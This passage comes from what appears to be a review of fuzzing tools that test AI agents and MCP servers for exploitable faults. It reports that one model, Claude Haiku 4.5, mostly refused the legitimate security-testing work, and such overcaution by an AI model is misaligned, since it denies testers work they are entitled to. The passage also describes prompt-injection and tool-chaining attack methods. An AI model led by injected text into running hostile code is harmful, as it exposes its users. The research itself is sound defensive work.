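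| ChainFuzzer | A model writes requests | Differences between planned and actual tool calls | Program checks at dangerous operations |
| AgentVigil | Variations on a starting set of injected texts | How well earlier texts worked | Each benchmark's test of the attacker's goal |
| U-Fuzz | A program picks a change and a model may word it | Which memories the agent retrieves | Comparison with answers known in advance |
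| LogicHunter | Models write test code | Whether the tests run | A model that can read and run code |

Readers of a report should first check who or what judged the test results, because a wrong verdict ends up in the report, while a badly written input only wastes a test.

### How VIPER-MCP confirms a fault

VIPER-MCP, published in May 2026, starts with static analysis, which examines a server's code without running it. The analysis traces whether each tool's arguments can reach any of 367 functions that run commands, open network connections or handle files, and excludes routes on which the code makes a suitable check. This first pass gives only a position in a file for each suspect route, so a second pass identifies the tool that contains it.

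A language model then receives the suspect route, the tool's schema and the relevant code. It writes four requests in ordinary language, each meant to make an agent call that tool. An agent connected to the running server tries them. Code added to the server records every call to a watched function, with its arguments, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

Another model gives each attempt two scores, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the tester's value got. The next round changes the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, or the value if the tool was right but the value didn't get through. These scores replace code coverage, which can't show that an agent almost chose the right tool. A final model reads the records and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

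Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 repositories using GPT-5.4. It found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received numbers in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities, by the time the paper appeared. They counted each of the 106 only if the tester's value reached the dangerous function and had an observable effect. Elsewhere, VIPER-MCP counts reaching the function alone as a success, so its benchmark results may rest on that weaker standard.

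The benchmark consisted of 130 servers with known faults. VIPER-MCP missed ten of them, or 7.7%. Cisco's scanner missed 73.1%, and MCPSafetyScanner, whose agents probe a server without guidance from its code, missed 63.8%. But VIPER-MCP had discovered the faults in 67 of the servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of fault that it doesn't look for, such as database injection, so all ten must have been among the other 63 servers, a miss rate of about 16%. The paper gives no separate figures for the other two scanners on those 63.

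The feedback helped. When the researchers chose at random, rather than by score, which request to develop further, the number of servers with a confirmed fault fell from 120 to 77.

### The rerun on ToFu's servers

Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the 273 servers that they had used to test ToFu. Its static stage flagged 48 servers, and its agent confirmed a fault on 11 of them. Their totals also show how these results line up with ToFu's:

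| VIPER-MCP's result | ToFu found a bug on the server | ToFu found no bug |
|---|---|---|
| Agent confirmed a fault | 7 | 4 |
| Static stage flagged the server, but the agent confirmed nothing | 29 | 8 |

The four servers that only VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed all have tools meant to run code or scripts. On one of them, the agent used a script tool to read a system file, and VIPER-MCP's judge counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts is the tool's stated purpose. The two oracles use different definitions of a fault, so more testing would not have resolved the difference.

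Sun and colleagues would presumably agree with ToFu here, since their paper excludes tools designed for such operations. But their program confirmed all four in the rerun, so a person apparently has to apply the exclusion. VIPER-MCP's records can prove that a dangerous function ran with the tester's value, but not that the tool should have prevented it.

The paper reports a false-alarm rate of zero for VIPER-MCP, which raised no alarm on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such faults. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 56 of them and Cisco's scanner flagged 32. In the rerun, however, four of VIPER-MCP's 11 confirmed exploits would be false alarms under the paper's own rule.

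On the 29 servers in the bottom row, ToFu had found a bug and the static stage had found a suspect route, but the agent confirmed nothing. On some of these servers, the bug and the route may concern different faults, because ToFu also reports kinds of fault that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for. On the directus-mcp server, however, both pointed to SSRF, in which a server connects to an address it should refuse. VIPER-MCP's agent called the tool with a harmless public address, which could not expose the fault, while ToFu exposed it by sending hostile addresses directly.

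VIPER-MCP had probably found the same fault before, since its developers' list of vulnerabilities with CVE numbers includes an SSRF in directus-mcp. So the same method can confirm a fault in one campaign and miss it in another.

The rerun also confirmed faults much more often than the original scan. The agent confirmed a fault on 4% of the servers, while the scan found one new vulnerability per 376 repositories. Every server in the rerun could start and complete at least one call, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many of their repositories could. The scan proves that some published servers have exploitable faults, but it can't show how common they are.

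### What a failed attempt leaves open

If a request makes an agent trigger a fault, that proves the fault exploitable through that agent. A failed search proves much less, as Sun and colleagues showed by changing the models. They tried five models in the roles that write and score the requests, and combined each with five models for the agent. All 130 servers had a known fault:

| Model that writes and scores requests | Servers on which VIPER-MCP triggered a fault, depending on the agent's model |
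|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 to 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 to 80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71 to 75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 to 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 2 |

Changing the agent's model altered the number of servers on which VIPER-MCP triggered a fault by at most ten. Changing the model that wrote and scored the requests had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused this work, so a tester who relied on it would have confirmed almost none of the faults. With the larger GPT-5.4 in every role, VIPER-MCP triggered a fault on 120 servers.

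Agents also change the values they pass to tools. Sun and colleagues describe one fault that took five rounds to confirm and another that took eight, largely because the agent kept replacing an unusual value with an ordinary one. Such replacements can accidentally avoid triggering a tool's fault, but another model may not make them.

The developer of an MCP server usually can't control which agents connect to it, so a fault that direct fuzzing has confirmed is worth repairing even if no test agent has reached it. Someone who runs a single agent can use confirmed requests to decide which repairs are most urgent.

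VIPER-MCP assumes an attacker who can write to the agent directly or supply text that the agent has instructions to process. If a request exploits `save_attachment` under this assumption, the same text might still fail in a stranger's email. Testing that would require planting the text in an email and giving the agent an ordinary task, as in AgentDojo.

### Faults that need several tools

Before VIPER-MCP, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar search on complete agents in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. Their program, AgentFuzz, uses directed fuzzing, which steers inputs towards chosen parts of the code instead of rewarding any new coverage. It targets places where a hostile request could reach a sensitive operation. The vulnerabilities it found have received 23 CVE numbers.

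A later program, AgentDoS, looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources. Here too, a model writes the starting requests, after AgentDoS analyzes how the agent acquires and releases resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that the program found 36 new vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents, and that these have led to 15 CVE numbers.

Other faults appear only when an agent combines tools. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for a fix to a software bug, then downloads, saves and runs a script. Each step suits the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply the code the agent runs.

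ChainFuzzer starts from tools that can do something dangerous and works backwards to tools that could supply their input, either directly or through a file or database. A model discards tool sequences that no realistic task would need. For each remaining sequence, a model writes a request, and ChainFuzzer compares the agent's calls with the planned ones. If the agent departs from the plan, for example because a file it needed didn't exist, the model revises that part of the request. Once the agent has followed the sequence five times in a row, ChainFuzzer adds a test value, and a program checks whether that value affects the dangerous operation.

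The researchers tested ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents, and 302 of these (83%) needed more than one tool. The researchers checked 200 of the proposed tool sequences by hand and found that 183 were correct at every step. The whole test took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens.

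ChainFuzzer's results also depended heavily on how the requests were worded. On the same 200 sequences, agents completed the planned calls in 27.05% of runs with the original requests and 95.45% with the revised ones. Without the revision step, ChainFuzzer would have confirmed 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365.

Even a reliable request may not expose a fault. The researchers repeated a single test value five times on each of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, and only 18.2% of the trials triggered the fault. A tester who tried each value once would, on average, have missed about four in five of these faults.

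The total of 365 vulnerabilities needs careful interpretation because ChainFuzzer's requests spell out the steps for the agent. Of these vulnerabilities, 225 assume a malicious user who gives such instructions. In the other 140, the hostile value came from outside material such as a web page, but the agent was still following a request that ChainFuzzer had tuned. The assessment of whether an ordinary user would ask for the same sequence relies on a model's judgement of which tasks are realistic.

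ChainFuzzer also defines a fault differently from ToFu. A tool that runs code can work exactly as described and still be part of a vulnerability if the code came from someone the user had no reason to trust. This definition is closer to an information-flow rule than to a check of one tool's contract, so adding ChainFuzzer's total to ToFu's would mix two kinds of finding.

### Fuzzing injected text

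AgentVigil can't access the agent's code, so it can't use coverage to guide its search. Instead, it scores injected texts by their results and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which to vary next, dividing its effort between texts that have scored well and texts it has hardly tried. Fuzzers have to make the same trade-off when selecting a stored input to vary. AgentVigil adapts its texts while testing an agent, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red in advance.

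*AgentVigil* reports high success rates on benchmarks and real agents, and finds that its attacks transfer to new tasks and other models. Testers of a new agent could start with these attacks, though attacks that work on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one, as happened in the public competition.

### Fuzzing an agent's memory

Many agents store facts from past conversations for later use. Suppose a user tells the mail agent that the garage has a new address. The agent may store the new address correctly and still use the old one. This can happen without an attacker, and inspecting the stored facts might not reveal the problem.

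U-Fuzz looks for failures in an agent's memory by changing either the question or the memory and keeping the other fixed. A rephrased question should get the same answer, an updated fact should replace the old one, and a deleted fact should not return. Because U-Fuzz makes each change itself, it can work out the correct result in advance. This largely solves the oracle problem for these cases without a written specification for the memory.

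Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with four simpler methods on long conversations, allowing 8,000 test runs each. In the memory system Mem0, U-Fuzz found an average of 45.3 distinct failures, while the other methods averaged between 12.7 and 27.7. In three other memory systems, U-Fuzz averaged between 53.7 and 73.3, and no other method averaged more than 35.7.

Coverage was again a poor predictor of the number of failures found. In the memory system Graphiti, a method guided only by coverage retrieved 47% of the stored memories at least once and found 30.3 failures, while U-Fuzz retrieved 46% and found 62. U-Fuzz also favours tests that retrieve a new combination of memories, even if earlier tests had retrieved each memory.

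U-Fuzz does not use its verdicts to guide the search, so a mistaken verdict cannot misdirect later tests, as the model judge's errors could in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. With GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent's model, U-Fuzz also found more failures than two simpler methods when it had access only to the agent's answers. In that setting, a tester can't tell whether the agent retrieved the wrong memory or misused the right one. None of these experiments included planted hostile memories, so they measure reliability, not resistance to attack.

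### Model judges that can check their answers

Milev and colleagues introduced ToolFuzz in 2025. Ananto and colleagues found that, on the 273 servers, it reported errors during calls to 200 tools and wrong answers from 114, or 237 different tools in all. A program can record the errors, but ToolFuzz relies on a model to judge whether an answer is wrong. If the 46% false rate given by Milev and colleagues applied here, about 52 of the 114 wrong-answer reports would be false.

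The rerun may understate ToolFuzz's performance. ToolFuzz can normally analyze a tool's code to choose argument values, but an MCP server runs as a separate process, so it had to choose them by type instead. Ananto and colleagues also used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to limit the cost.

LogicHunter's results suggest that a model judge becomes much more accurate when it can gather its own evidence. LogicHunter tests LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three frameworks in which the same error message can result from a bug in the framework or from a programmer misusing it. Its judge reads the documentation and source code, inspects values in the running program and runs small experiments before it decides. Long and colleagues report that 91.17% of its bug verdicts were correct, compared with 29.27% for the best judge that worked from a fixed set of information. LogicHunter found 40 new bugs,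 of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

That judge could compare the program's behaviour with documentation and code, but a judge of the mail agent would still have to infer what the user wanted.
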